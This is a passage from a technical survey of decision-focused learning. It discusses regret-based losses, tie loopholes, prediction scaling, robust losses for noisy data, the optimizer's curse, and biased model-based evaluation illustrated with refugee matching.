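Bucarey, Calderón and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-focused predictions via pessimistic bilevel optimization*, give an example in which predicting a tie scores best under the optimistic formulation. A buyer may take at most one of two items. The items are worth 4 and 3.5 in one training case, and 2 and 3 in the other. A straight line predicts each item's value from a single feature, which is 1 and 0 for the items in the first case and 0 and −2 in the second. Any rising line favors the first item in both cases, for an average regret of 0.5. Any falling line favors the second item in both cases, for an average regret of 0.25, which is the lowest a sloped line can achieve. Least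 squares fits a rising line, so its average regret is 0.5. Predicting zero for everything gives an optimistic regret of 0, although a buyer using those predictions might take nothing and lose 3.5 on average.

Elmachtoub and Grigas close this loophole by assuming that ties go as badly as possible:

worst-case regret = max over w in W*(ĉ) of c·w − c·w*(c)

Both (0, 0) and (11, 11) now have a regret of 2. The definition agrees with ordinary regret when only one decision is optimal under ĉ, which is almost always the case. Liu instead assumes a fixed tie-breaking rule, so the zero predictor makes the same decision every time and is scored on that decision. But the score depends on an arbitrary detail of the solver, such as the order in which it lists the routes.

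The SPO+ loss doesn't reward ties either. At ĉ = 0, it equals the true cost of the worst feasible decision minus that of the best, which here is 12 − 10 = 2. Its subgradient there is nonzero, so training moves the prediction away from the tie.

### What worst-case training costs

Training directly on worst-case regret means solving

minimize over θ: the average over training cases of [ max over w in W*(ĉ) of c·w − c·w*(c) ]

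where θ stands for the predictor's parameters. Optimizers call this a pessimistic bilevel problem. "Bilevel" means that one optimization problem has another among its constraints, and "pessimistic" means that ties at the lower level go against the upper one. There are really three nested steps: the optimizer finds the decisions with the lowest predicted cost, the loss picks the worst of them, and training adjusts θ to make that worst decision as good as possible.

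Bucarey and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for linear predictors, even with a single training record, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. An earlier hardness result by Elmachtoub and Grigas relied on the difficulty of minimizing classification errors, but that task is easy with only one record.

The new proof shows how ties create the difficulty. It encodes 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause in a list. In the encoded problem, a decision consists of a truth value for each variable and a score for each clause. A satisfied clause must score 1, while an unsatisfied one may score anything from 0 to 1. The true objective rewards high scores, but the predictor can put costs only on the truth values, so all permitted scores tie. If ties are broken in the worst way, every unsatisfied clause scores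 0, and the predictor can achieve the maximum score only by making the optimizer choose truth values that solve the 3SAT problem. If ties are broken favorably, every clause scores 1 whatever the truth values, so the predictor doesn't need to solve it.

Jiménez and colleagues approach the problem by adding constraints gradually. Their algorithm starts with a few candidate decisions for each training case and finds the θ that would be best if these were the only options. It then finds the worst tied decision under that θ, adds it to the candidates and repeats. To make this workable, they count a decision as tied if its predicted cost is within a small amount ε of the lowest. They tested the algorithm on a ten-item knapsack problem with 100 to 500 training records. Given half an hour per training set, their faster version proved its solution optimal on two of the six sets.

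The exact method's extra work didn't clearly improve results on new data. In 18 comparisons without regularization, it always had the lowest training regret or tied for the lowest. On new data, it tied with SPO+ eight times and did worse ten times when SPO+ had a complete list of the linear inequalities that define the feasible set. That list is practical only for small problems. Without it, SPO+ did much worse when the predictor was badly misspecified, and the exact method had a real advantage in those cases.

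*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) applies gradient methods to worst-case regret for a larger model, a network with 45,445 parameters trained on 12,187 observations. Like earlier work, it treats decisions within a set tolerance of the predicted optimum as tied.

### A loss that shrinks the predictions

Some surrogate losses bring the zero prediction back. One contrastive loss, which Mandi and colleagues examine, is the predicted cost of the truly best decision minus the predicted cost of the chosen one:

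ĉ·w*(c) − ĉ·w*(ĉ)

If the predictor outputs (12, 10) when the truth is (10, 12), the loss is 12 − 10 = 2. Dividing both predictions by ten cuts the loss to 0.2, although the van still takes the wrong route. Predicting zero for both routes reduces the loss to zero. When no predictor gets every training case right, the average loss can reach zero only if some predictions are tied.

The standard fix is to add the regret to this loss. The prediction (12, 10) then has a loss of 4, and shrinking the prediction cannot bring the loss below 2. If each case has only one optimal decision, the combined loss is zero only when the regret is zero.

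But adding regret to the loss doesn't change the gradient, because the gradient of regret is zero almost everywhere, as the first section explained. Mandi and colleagues point out that the loss therefore produces the same training steps with or without regret, unless the optimizer is smoothed. Each step lowers the predicted cost of the truly best decision and raises that of the chosen one, and the steps stop as soon as the two decisions are the same.

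In one of the paper's examples, the task is to pick the more valuable of two items, worth 5 and 10. Predictions of 8 and 8.01 are enough to stop training, although a tiny disturbance would reverse the choice. SPO+ would continue training until the predicted gap was 2.5. In the paper's experiments, the contrastive loss without smoothing led to significantly higher regret on new cases than SPO+. With smoothing, which gives the added regret a gradient near the boundary, the contrastive loss had the lowest regret of the variants compared.

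### Wrong loss or failed search

Comparing the training loss of the suspect predictor with that of a sensible alternative, such as one trained for accuracy, can show whether the loss or the search is at fault. If the suspect predictor has the lower loss, the loss is wrong. In the example of Bucarey and colleagues, the zero predictor has an optimistic regret of 0 and least squares has 0.5, so improving the search would make matters worse. If the alternative has the lower loss, the search has failed, and a different starting point, step size or way of estimating the gradient may help.

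Problems of scale are usually cases of failed search. Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number leaves the decision unchanged, so (10, 12), (1000, 1200) and (0.01, 0.012) all have zero regret. As a neural network's weights change during training, its predictions can therefore grow or shrink a great deal without affecting regret. This can cause problems because many training methods are sensitive to scale. They estimate a gradient by disturbing the predicted costs by an amount fixed in advance and measuring how the decision changes.

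### When the predictions outgrow the disturbance

Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, analyze this mismatch using the stability radius. This is the largest distance that a cost vector can move, in any direction, without changing the best decision. For (10, 12), adding 1 to the first cost and subtracting 1 from the second creates a tie. That change has length √2, so the stability radius is about 1.41. (Spitzer and Sanson give the full gap between the two costs as the radius, which is too large by a factor of √2.) Multiplying the costs by 100 multiplies the radius by 100 as well. In general, for a disturbance δ and a positive number α,

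w*(αĉ + δ) = w*(ĉ + δ/α)

so making the predictions 100 times larger has the same effect as making the disturbance 100 times smaller.

Spitzer and Sanson call the noise-averaging method of Berthet and colleagues DPO, for differentiable perturbed optimizers. Suppose the noise on each route is standard normal and the predictor outputs (12, 10) when the truth is (10, 12). About 8 percent of the noisy copies lead to the right route, so training can detect that a change would help. At (120, 100), the noise is practically never large enough to change the route, so every copy leads to the same wrong one and the estimated gradient is zero.

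When the predictions are (0.12, 0.10), the choice of route depends almost entirely on the noise. The first route is chosen 49 percent of the time, and swapping the two predictions would raise this only to 51 percent. Spitzer and Sanson argue that gradients in this range can be misleading. The gradient still points in the right direction with two routes, but on a large street grid the noise produces widely scattered routes, and comparing them gives little information about how to improve the route that the predictions currently favor.

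In SPO+, the true costs act as the disturbance. Its update compares the truly best decision, w*(c), with w*(2ĉ − c). If the predictions are tiny compared with the true costs, the latter becomes w*(−c), the worst possible decision, whatever the predictions are. If the predictions are huge, it becomes w*(ĉ), and the update direction is

w*(c) − w*(ĉ)

The contrastive loss uses this direction, which matches the gradient of the Fenchel–Young loss, a standard way to train a model to copy known solutions. Spitzer and Sanson call the change a collapse from learning by experience into learning by imitation. The true costs now affect the update only by determining which route was best, so it makes no difference whether the other route took two minutes or two hours longer.

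A third method, differentiable black-box (DBB), compares the decision for ĉ with the decision for ĉ + βc, where β is a fixed number. It fails in the opposite order to SPO+:

| Method | Predictions far too large | Predictions far too small |
|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | Imitates known solutions | Same update for every prediction |
| DPO | No signal | Update reflects only the noise |
| DBB | No signal | Imitates known solutions |

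Imitating good solutions can work well. When Mandi and colleagues tested several methods on knapsack problems with 400 and 500 items, a Fenchel–Young loss, which trains a model by imitation, achieved the lowest regret. Spitzer and Sanson therefore seem to go too far in treating imitation as merely a loss of signal. However, a user who chose a method because it weighs mistakes by how much they worsen the decision may be getting one that doesn't.

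### Limiting the size of the predictions

The remedy that Spitzer and Sanson propose is to rescale the predicted costs before disturbing them. They test two formulas:

normalized: ĉ / ‖ĉ‖

capped: ĉ / (1 + ‖ĉ‖/κ)

Neither normalizing nor capping changes the decision. Normalizing gives every prediction a length of 1, while capping keeps the length below κ but barely changes short predictions. With κ = 100, a prediction of length 1 shrinks to 0.99, and one of length 10,000 shrinks to about 99.

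Both put an upper limit on the stability radius, but neither prevents it from becoming too small. The prediction (1000, 1002) has a gap of 2 minutes. Normalization shrinks the gap to 0.0014, far less than ordinary noise, because the large average shared by the two costs accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) had already addressed this problem by removing changes to the costs that don't affect the optimizer's solution, for instance by subtracting the average. Here that gives (−1, 1), which normalizes to (−0.71, 0.71), a gap of about 1.4.

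Spitzer and Sanson tested rescaling on three shortest-path tasks and three matching tasks, with ten training runs for each. The table shows the average regret, in percent, on the shortest-path tasks.

| Training method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.29 | 10.12 | 19.79 |
| SPO+ | 21.24 | 10.07 | 8.43 |
| SPO+, capped | 15.40 | 10.40 | 8.50 |
| DPO | 17.73 | 11.83 | 125.57 |
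| DPO, capped | 16.30 | 11.18 | 15.72 |
| DBB | 16.55 | 11.92 | 10.15 |
| DBB, capped | 16.41 | 10.83 | 11.29 |

Across all six tasks, capping lowered regret in 14 of 18 comparisons and normalizing lowered it in 12. Most of the differences were small, and on the matching tasks every method had a regret of about 88 to 93 percent. The large gains came where the original method had done unusually badly, especially for DPO on the third task. We would expect this pattern if rescaling prevents occasional breakdowns and otherwise does little, but ordinary benchmarks can't show whether scale caused the breakdowns.

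Spitzer and Sanson therefore built a problem to provoke one. Its three possible decisions, A, B and C, are the corners of a triangle. A is always correct, and C is a terrible choice because it lies 10 or 100 times as far out as the others, in roughly the wrong direction. Each case rotates the triangle by a random angle, and a neural network must predict the costs from that angle. Training, validation and testing each used 100 cases.

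With ordinary DPO, the share of training cases that led to C didn't reliably fall to zero. When it did, the share of validation cases often stayed well above zero. The network had corrected individual training cases without learning how to avoid C at other angles, and Spitzer and Sanson conclude that it only memorized them. The problem couldn't be seen in the validation loss, which didn't rise as it usually does with overfitting. With capping, the share fell to zero in both sets. The problem with ordinary DPO was worse when C was 100 times as far out.

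This is good evidence that capping prevents the failure, but the evidence that scale causes it is less direct, because the plots show the decisions and the loss but not the size of the predictions. A plausible explanation is that a choice as bad as C produces very large updates, which can make some predictions so large that the noise no longer changes their decisions.

### Flat stretches and stalled training

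A prediction that is too large for the noise is on a plateau, where the loss is high but its gradient is zero. Smoothing the optimizer also leaves plateaus, like the one around −7 in the first section's one-variable example. A predictor that had to handle only that case would stay at −7. In a network that handles many cases, updates for the other cases change the shared parameters and can move the prediction, but nothing pushes it toward the right decision. The average loss can therefore fall steadily while a few cases remain stuck. The gradient can also vanish in non-linear convex problems, and *You Shall Pass* (2023) describes when this happens.

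*Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compares the curvature of the decision loss and the prediction loss on a portfolio problem. It computes the eigenvalues of each loss's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. Large eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and eigenvalues near zero to directions in which it hardly curves. After two passes through the data, the decision loss's eigenvalues clustered near zero, while the prediction loss's were more spread out, with a few large ones.

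They also compared the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss on the problem of dividing an advertising budget among websites. The prediction loss gradient was typically 10 to 1000 times as long, and the two usually pointed in conflicting directions.

Jeon and colleagues describe the decision loss as flat in stretches and sharp where it jumps, but their measurements support the flatness better than the sharpness. The Hessian alone can't establish even the flatness, because a steep but straight slope also has no curvature. The conflict between gradient directions is more informative than the ratio of gradient lengths because it doesn't depend on units. Multiplying the decision loss by 100 would make its gradient 100 times as long without changing its direction.

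Mandi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training stalls. They trained predictors for shortest-path, knapsack and facility-location problems through a smoothed optimizer, minimizing either regret itself or a surrogate. On new cases, the predictors trained to minimize a surrogate consistently had lower regret, as one would expect if minimizing regret directly often gets stuck.

Jeon and colleagues' results also suggest that the search is fragile, though not only in decision-focused training. On the simpler of their two knapsack problems, training on the decision loss alone gave an average normalized regret of 0.190, with a spread of 0.301 across runs. Giving the prediction loss a tenth of the weight cut these to 0.065 and 0.041. But training on the prediction loss alone was just as erratic, with an average of 0.258 and a spread of 0.318, so the shape of the decision loss can't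 be the whole explanation.

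## How does noise in past outcomes mislead training and inflate the promised result?

Even a perfect search can pick the wrong decision, because past outcomes are partly luck. Suppose route A always takes 10 minutes, while route B takes 8 minutes with probability 0.6 and 16 minutes with probability 0.4. B averages 11.2 minutes, so A is the better choice. But B will have the shorter recorded time on 60 percent of days.

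With unlimited records, minimizing empirical regret still selects the route that is faster on average. A van that always takes A loses 2 minutes on 60 percent of days, so its average empirical regret is 1.2 minutes. A van that always takes B loses 6 minutes on 40 percent of days, so its average is 2.4 minutes. The difference of 1.2 minutes equals the difference between the routes' average times. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023) notes that, in general, the predictors that minimize average empirical regret over the full distribution of outcomes also minimize expected regret. The paper focuses on what happens when records are few or noisy.

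After one recorded day, B looks faster with probability 0.6. The probability falls to 0.36 after two days, because one slow day raises B's average to 12, and to 0.216 after three. It rises to 0.337 after five days, because one slow day among five leaves B's average at 9.6. It falls to 0.167 after ten days and to about 0.013 after fifty.

A dispatcher who picks the route with the lowest average recorded time will make the same mistakes as one who minimizes empirical regret. Regret subtracts the time of the route that was best in hindsight, which is the same whichever route the dispatcher picks, so the route with the lowest total regret is also the one with the lowest average recorded time.

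### What regression adds

Accuracy training can do better when different cases share a structure. Suppose route A still takes 10 minutes, but route B tends to flood and takes 4 + x minutes on average after x millimeters of rain. B is faster on average below 6 mm. The records cover five days, with 0, 3, 5, 8 and 11 mm of rain. B's times match its averages except on the 5 mm day, when a breakdown made the trip take 12 minutes instead of 9.

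Any rising line that reaches 10 minutes between 3 and 5 mm of rain has zero empirical regret. A line that reaches it at 4 mm would send the van along A whenever the rain is between 4 and 6 mm, although B is faster by up to 2 minutes. The least-squares line reaches 10 minutes at 5.4 mm, so the van loses time only on days with 5.4 to 6 mm, and at most 0.6 minutes on average. Its empirical regret is still worse, at 0.4 minutes a day, because it would send the van along B on the day of the breakdown.

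Least squares does better because it uses all five days to estimate the line, and the slow trip looks like noise next to the other four. Regret uses much less of the data. Moving the crossing point changes the regret only on the days it passes over, so the times at 0 mm and 11 mm don't help determine its position near 5 mm.

This advantage depends on B's times following a straight line. If they followed a curve, the distant days could pull the crossing point away from the correct place, as in the first section's example. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) notes that when the model is well-specified, accuracy training also approaches the best decisions faster than decision-focused training as data accumulate.

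### Copying the winner in hindsight

Many decision-focused methods train toward w\*(c), the decision that was best given the costs that occurred, rather than minimizing empirical regret. For these methods, the number of days on which each route was best does matter. The Fenchel–Young loss from the previous section adjusts the predictions until the optimizer, given noisy copies of them, chooses each route as often as that route was best in hindsight. In the example with routes A and B, this means choosing B 60 percent of the time, which requires a lower predicted time for B. Without the noise, the optimizer always picks B, and more records only make this outcome more certain.

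SPO+ makes the same mistake in this example. If g is the predicted time of B minus that of A, the average SPO+ loss is

0.6 × max(0, 2g + 2) + 0.4 × max(0, 6 − 2g)

This is lowest at g = −1, which favors B. The result does not contradict Elmachtoub and Grigas's theorem, because the theorem assumes that costs are symmetric about their average, and B's times are skewed, with frequent small gains and occasional large losses.

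Schutte and colleagues connect the problem to variance. They consider a choice of one option from several, whose costs are independent and symmetric and all average zero. Some options have a variance close to zero, and the others vary widely. With s steady options and v variable ones, the probability that a particular option is best in hindsight is

steady: (1/s) × (1/2)ᵛ

variable: (1/v) × (1 − (1/2)ᵛ)

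With one steady option and three variable ones, the steady option is the best choice only when all three variable options turn out worse, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. Each variable option is the best choice about 29 percent of the time. Schutte and colleagues argue that training therefore updates the predictions for variable options more often and leaves those for steady options less accurate.

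The theorem is narrower than this argument. With one option of each kind, each wins half the time, so variance alone doesn't distort a choice between two routes. B misleads because of its skew. The theorem also assumes that every option is equally good on average, so it shows which options win in hindsight but not that training ends in a worse decision.

### The coffee stand

Too few records can mislead training even without noise. Schutte and colleagues illustrate this with the owner of a coffee stand, who turns each day's chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate. A linear model predicts each product's profit from the temperature. In the records, hot chocolate earned the most on cold days and ice cream on hot days. Interpolating between the recorded days suggests that cookies would earn the most on mild days, but cookies didn't earn the most on any recorded day.

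Empirical regret is zero as long as the lines for hot chocolate and ice cream are highest on the right days. The line for cookies can be almost anywhere below them on those days, so training will probably leave it too low and the owner will never make cookies. A set of lines that recommends cookies on mild days also has zero empirical regret, but minimizing empirical regret doesn't favor it over the others. Squared error also gives poor decisions in this example, because straight lines don't fit the profits well.

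### Three more robust losses

Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that depend less on the single decision that was best in hindsight. Their robust optimization loss replaces that decision, w\*(c), with the one that has the lowest worst-case cost if the recorded costs are somewhat wrong. In their experiments, each cost could be off by up to 50 percent, with a limit on the total deviation. On a grid with 180 streets, this limit would allow 45 streets to be off by the full amount.

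The top-k loss measures regret against the average of the k best decisions in hindsight, with k set to 10. At the coffee stand, it would reward the owner's model for predicting the profit of a close runner-up such as cookies.

For each recorded case, the nearest-neighbor loss uses the 10 cases with the most similar features. It mixes each neighbor's costs half and half with the case's own costs, then averages the regret over the 10 mixtures. If the neighbors have the same average costs and independent noise, this removes about 70 percent of the variance.

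The robust optimization and top-k losses change only the decision used for comparison. Because that decision doesn't depend on the prediction, the gradient of regret stays the same, and these losses help only with methods such as SPO+ and Fenchel–Young, whose updates contain the comparison decision w\*(c). The nearest-neighbor loss also changes the costs used to judge the predicted decision. All three losses require some extra optimization before training but add none to each pass through the data.

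The main experiments used shortest paths on a 10-by-10 grid and tours of 20 locations, with 20 generated datasets for each setting. The linear predictors were badly misspecified because the true costs followed a polynomial of degree 6. To add noise, Schutte and colleagues multiplied each cost by a random number, which ranged from 0 to 2 at the highest noise level. The table shows average regret on new cases, in percent.

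| Task | Records | Noise | Accuracy | SPO+ | SPO+, neighbors | Fenchel–Young | Fenchel–Young, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 100 | None | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Path | 100 | High | 67.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Path | 1,000 | None | 13.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Path | 1,000 | High | 53.2 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| Tour | 100 | None | 22.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
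| Tour | 100 | High | 45.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 |
| Tour | 1,000 | None | 21.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Tour | 1,000 | High | 41.4 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 26.8 | 22.2 |

When noise is high, the regret figures make the decisions look worse than they were. Regret on new cases is measured against the best decision in hindsight, which no forecast could reliably find, so even the best possible predictor would have substantial regret.

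On the path task with 100 noisy records, Fenchel–Young training was no better than accuracy training. The nearest-neighbor loss cut regret by 11 percentage points for Fenchel–Young and by less than 5 for SPO+. This fits the explanation above, since the Fenchel–Young loss trains the model to copy whichever decision was best in each record, while SPO+ also uses the costs, and the noise here was symmetric.

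But luck can't explain the improvements without noise, because the decision that looked best in hindsight really was the best one. Those improvements probably have more to do with scarce data, as at the coffee stand. With 1,000 noise-free records, averaging over neighbors made the SPO+ results on the path task slightly worse, presumably because it blurred real differences between cases.

Across the two tasks, the robust losses were significantly better than empirical regret in 24 of 36 comparisons with 100 records, and never significantly worse. With 1,000 records, they were significantly better in 13 and worse in 4. A third task, scheduling machines around real electricity prices, produced only two significant differences, both in favor of a robust loss. Schutte and colleagues didn't tune the settings of the new losses, so tuning may improve these results.

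All three losses are still designed to lower average regret. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) instead aims to reduce the average regret of the worst cases, which matters when rare bad decisions are especially harmful.

### When some of the records are wrong

Noise can also come from faulty records. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) considers a user who has many unreliable records and a small set of checked ones. Its method keeps ordinary squared-error training but gives more weight to records that improve decisions on the checked cases.

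The method first fits the predictor to the unreliable records. For each checked case, it then uses the reduced cost to measure how close the prediction is to a boundary where the decision would change. The reduced cost is the predicted extra cost of moving away from the chosen corner of the feasible set along one of the set's edges. With two routes, it is the difference between their predicted costs.

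An influence function then estimates how the fitted parameters would move if one training record had slightly more weight. Combining this with the reduced cost shows whether the record makes the current decision more or less secure. For a linear predictor trained on squared error, the effect of record j on checked case v is

−(δ·rⱼ) × κ(v, j)

where δ is the direction of the edge, rⱼ is the predicted cost minus the recorded cost for record j, and κ measures how similar the features of the two cases are. A record therefore has a large effect on a decision if its error points across the boundary and its features resemble those of the case.

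Zhang and colleagues average these effects over the checked cases, reversing the sign where the current decision is wrong. Records that support right decisions or undermine wrong ones therefore get high scores. Each record's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, and the algorithm refits the predictor with the new weights. The main version does this five times.

In a shortest-path test with 400 training records, 20 percent of them corrupted, and 100 checked records, reweighting lowered average regret from 1.003 to 0.944. Training on fully clean data gave 0.851, so reweighting removed 39 percent of the regret that the corruption added. A similar method based on the SPO+ loss removed about 30 percent. On random linear programs, reweighting lowered regret only from 0.356 to 0.345, while training on clean data gave 0.279.

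In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, training on decisions with little data made the results worse. Least squares on the 100 checked records alone gave a regret of 0.999. When they started from that fit and continued with SPO+ on the same records, regret rose to 1.091. It also rose, from 0.378 to 0.441, when the true costs were a polynomial of degree 4 and the predictor was still linear, even though decision-focused training should help most when the model is misspecified. With 30 features and only 100 records, the SPO+ training probably fitted noise, and stopping it earlier might have limited the harm.

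The reweighting method also has limits. With a small neural network as the predictor, the five-round version raised regret from 1.432 to 1.451, while a simpler version lowered it to 1.396. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors in the influence estimates accumulate over the rounds. The method also did worse than training on all the data with equal weights when there were very few checked records, and worse than training on the checked records alone when there were many.

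### Why the chosen option disappoints

Noise also makes the expected result look too good. If the dispatcher predicts the times for routes A and B from one recorded day, the prediction for B is 8 minutes with probability 0.6, and the dispatcher chooses B. Otherwise the dispatcher chooses A, with a prediction of 10 minutes. The predicted time of the chosen route averages 8.8 minutes, but the actual journey averages 10.72. With three recorded days, the predicted time averages 9.57 minutes and the actual journey 10.26. In both cases the predictions for each route are right on average, and the bias comes from choosing the route with the lower prediction.

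James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is also called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. The general proof uses Jensen's inequality. The predicted cost of the chosen decision is the minimum over w of ĉ·w, which is a concave function of ĉ. The average of a concave function is never more than its value at the average, so

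E[min over w of ĉ·w] ≤ min over w of E[ĉ]·w

If the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side is the true average cost of the best decision. The true average cost of the chosen decision can't be lower than that, so its predicted cost is too low on average. When the goal is to maximize profit, the predicted profit is too high on average.

More options usually make the problem worse. Suppose several routes all average 10 minutes, and each prediction is independently 1 minute too high or too low, with equal probability. With two routes, the lowest prediction averages 9.5 minutes. With ten, it is 9 minutes with probability 1,023/1,024.

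Decision-focused training doesn't fix this, because regret depends on the true cost of the decision, c·w\*(ĉ), and not on its predicted cost, ĉ·w\*(ĉ). As the previous section described, multiplying all the predicted costs by the same positive number leaves the decision unchanged, so a model can predict a journey of 1 minute or 1,000 minutes with the same regret. Training for accuracy penalizes such errors, although the optimizer still favors options whose costs happen to be underestimated. In Lee, Bae and Jeon's portfolio experiments, decision-focused training greatly increased the overestimates for the stocks the optimizer chose.

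Regret on the training data is also too optimistic. Training selects parameters because they do well on those particular records, so by the same argument, the average cost of the resulting decisions tends to be lower on those records than on new cases.

### Measuring the decision instead

The dispatcher can avoid both biases by setting aside some days before training and averaging the real times of the chosen routes on those days. This calculation uses the prediction only to select a route. If the rule for choosing routes was fixed beforehand and future days resemble the ones set aside, the result is an unbiased estimate of the van's average time then.

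This is why the earlier experiments can be informative about decisions even when the predictions are badly wrong. But regret measured on held-out days still includes luck. Always taking A is the best possible rule in the first example, yet its empirical regret is 1.2 minutes. The useful figure is the difference in regret between two rules on the same days, or the cost itself.

The curse also returns if the user tries many models and reports the lowest held-out regret among them. Schutte and colleagues avoided this by using one set of cases to choose when to stop training and a separate set to report results.

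### Correcting the bias without holding data out

Holding data out leaves less for training, which hurts most when records are scarce. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, instead estimate the bias and remove it. Their method starts with the average cost on the training data and adds

correction = −(1/n) × average of ∇h·IF

where n is the number of records, ∇h is the gradient of a record's cost with respect to the fitted parameters, and IF is the record's influence function, as in the reweighting method above. When training minimizes cost, a record tends to pull the parameters toward values that lower its own cost. The product is then negative on average and the correction is positive.

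Suppose a planner chooses a number x and incurs a loss of (x − ξ)², where ξ is an unknown demand with a variance of 4. With 20 past demands, the choice that minimizes the training loss is their mean. Its loss averages 3.8 on those demands and 4.2 on new ones. Here ∇h is 2(x − ξ) and IF is ξ − x, so their product averages about −8. The correction is therefore about 8/20 = 0.4, which closes the gap between the two average losses.

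The criterion generalizes the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models by how well they fit. It requires only one round of training. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all records but one, gives similar estimates but needs one round per record. Five-fold cross-validation needs only five rounds, but its estimates tend to be pessimistic because each round trains on a fifth fewer records. In a test with 40 assets and 100 records, results on the training data overstated how well portfolios would perform, while five-fold cross-validation understated it. The corrected estimate was accurate enough to identify the best setting for the portfolio method.

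The formula also suggests that training on decisions can make the bias larger. In a two-asset example, Iyengar and colleagues found a smaller bias when they fitted the distribution of returns first than when they trained its parameters on the portfolio's cost. Fitting the distribution moves the parameters partly in directions that don't affect the cost, whereas training on the cost moves them to reduce it. This is only one example, though, and a smaller bias doesn't mean a better portfolio.

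The correction requires the average cost to be smooth and curved in the parameters, which rules out linear problems such as finding the shortest path. For linear programs, Iyengar and colleagues first add a smoothing term based on entropy and later subtract its effect. They also derive a correction for the cost the fitted model predicts, but the corrected value equals the true cost only if the model is well-specified.

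### When nobody sees the alternative

After a journey, the dispatcher can look up the travel times on streets the van didn't use. Many other decisions leave no such record. An agency that settles a refugee in one city will never learn whether that person would have found work in another. To estimate how well a new rule would have done, researchers often use a model to fill in the missing outcomes.

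*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined how common this is by searching the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that estimate a model, optimize a decision with it and report an improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. In 53 of the 55, the reported improvement relied on a model's estimates of outcomes that nobody had observed. In 35, it was estimated with exactly the same model used to choose the decisions.

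Many of the papers gave no justification for this. Among those that did, 25 cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability across samples and 7 its calibration. Only 9 reported confidence intervals for the improvement, and none of these accounted for the optimization.

Bastani and colleagues show that the usual safeguards can all fail. In one example, the decision is a dose between 0 and 1, and the benefit rises steadily to 100 at 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data from randomly chosen doses, has a typical error of less than 6. But the line predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, so that dose is chosen even though its real benefit is zero. Evaluating the choice with a second line fitted to separate data doesn't help, because both datasets produce the same line.

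That model is misspecified, but a well-specified one can fail too. Suppose a refugee's chance of work depends on a personal trait x and not on the city, and almost everyone in the data went to city B. The data make it hard to tell whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between these two explanations, so the predicted effect of x is half as large in the other city. The model therefore recommends B for people with high x and the other city for everyone else. If x has a standard normal distribution and its true coefficient is b, the predicted average gain is about 0.2b, but the real gain is zero. The prediction error is small because so few people in the data went to the other city, and a second sample gives nearly the same answer.

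A larger simulation imitated the refugee-matching algorithm that Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed in 2018. It had 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to place. Each person's chance of finding work was half a personal effect and half a location effect. Because these effects did not interact and every location had to be filled, no assignment could change the expected number of people employed. Model-based evaluation still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real refugee matching ranged from 22 to 75 percent.

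The false gain varied by model and was largest for gradient-boosted trees. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data reduced the gain for these trees but didn't remove it. Resampling didn't reduce the gain for a penalized logistic regression. It nearly removed the gain for a type of random forest, but that model had large errors in other versions of the simulation.

An alternative called inverse probability weighting uses only observed outcomes. It keeps only the refugees whom the old system happened to send where the new rule would have, and divides each outcome by the probability of that placement. Someone who found work after a placement with a 2 percent probability counts as 50 people employed. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are known and the rule was chosen without seeing these outcomes. But it is very noisy with 43 locations, because few placements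 match and some of those get very large weights. In the simulation, it was too noisy to show whether the new assignments worked.

Bastani and colleagues say their simulation doesn't show that the real matching algorithms fail. They sent their criticism to the algorithms' developers before publication, and one team responded with a new evaluation. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used inverse probability weighting and variants that add a model's predictions but correct them with observed outcomes. The estimated gains were similar in size across methods and statistically significant in most cases. The original method could have reported a large gain when there was none, but in this application the gain seems to be real.

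It may also be possible to choose decisions whose benefits are easier to confirm. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, propose weighing the expected improvement against the chance that a later test on held-out outcomes will detect it. The easiest rules to confirm stay close to existing practice and change the probability of each treatment instead of assigning one with certainty. This keeps more of the old data relevant to the test, but the expected improvement is smaller.

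## When does training on decisions beat training on accuracy, and when does it lose?

In the previous section's rainfall example, least squares placed the switching point better than empirical regret did because it used all five days. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) show in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that this advantage can grow with more records if the model has the right form. In their smallest example, a single feature x is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, and the cost y is x plus normal noise with variance σ². The user picks a single number z between −1 and 1 and incurs a total cost of y·z, so the best choice is z = 1 when x is negative and z = −1 when x is positive.

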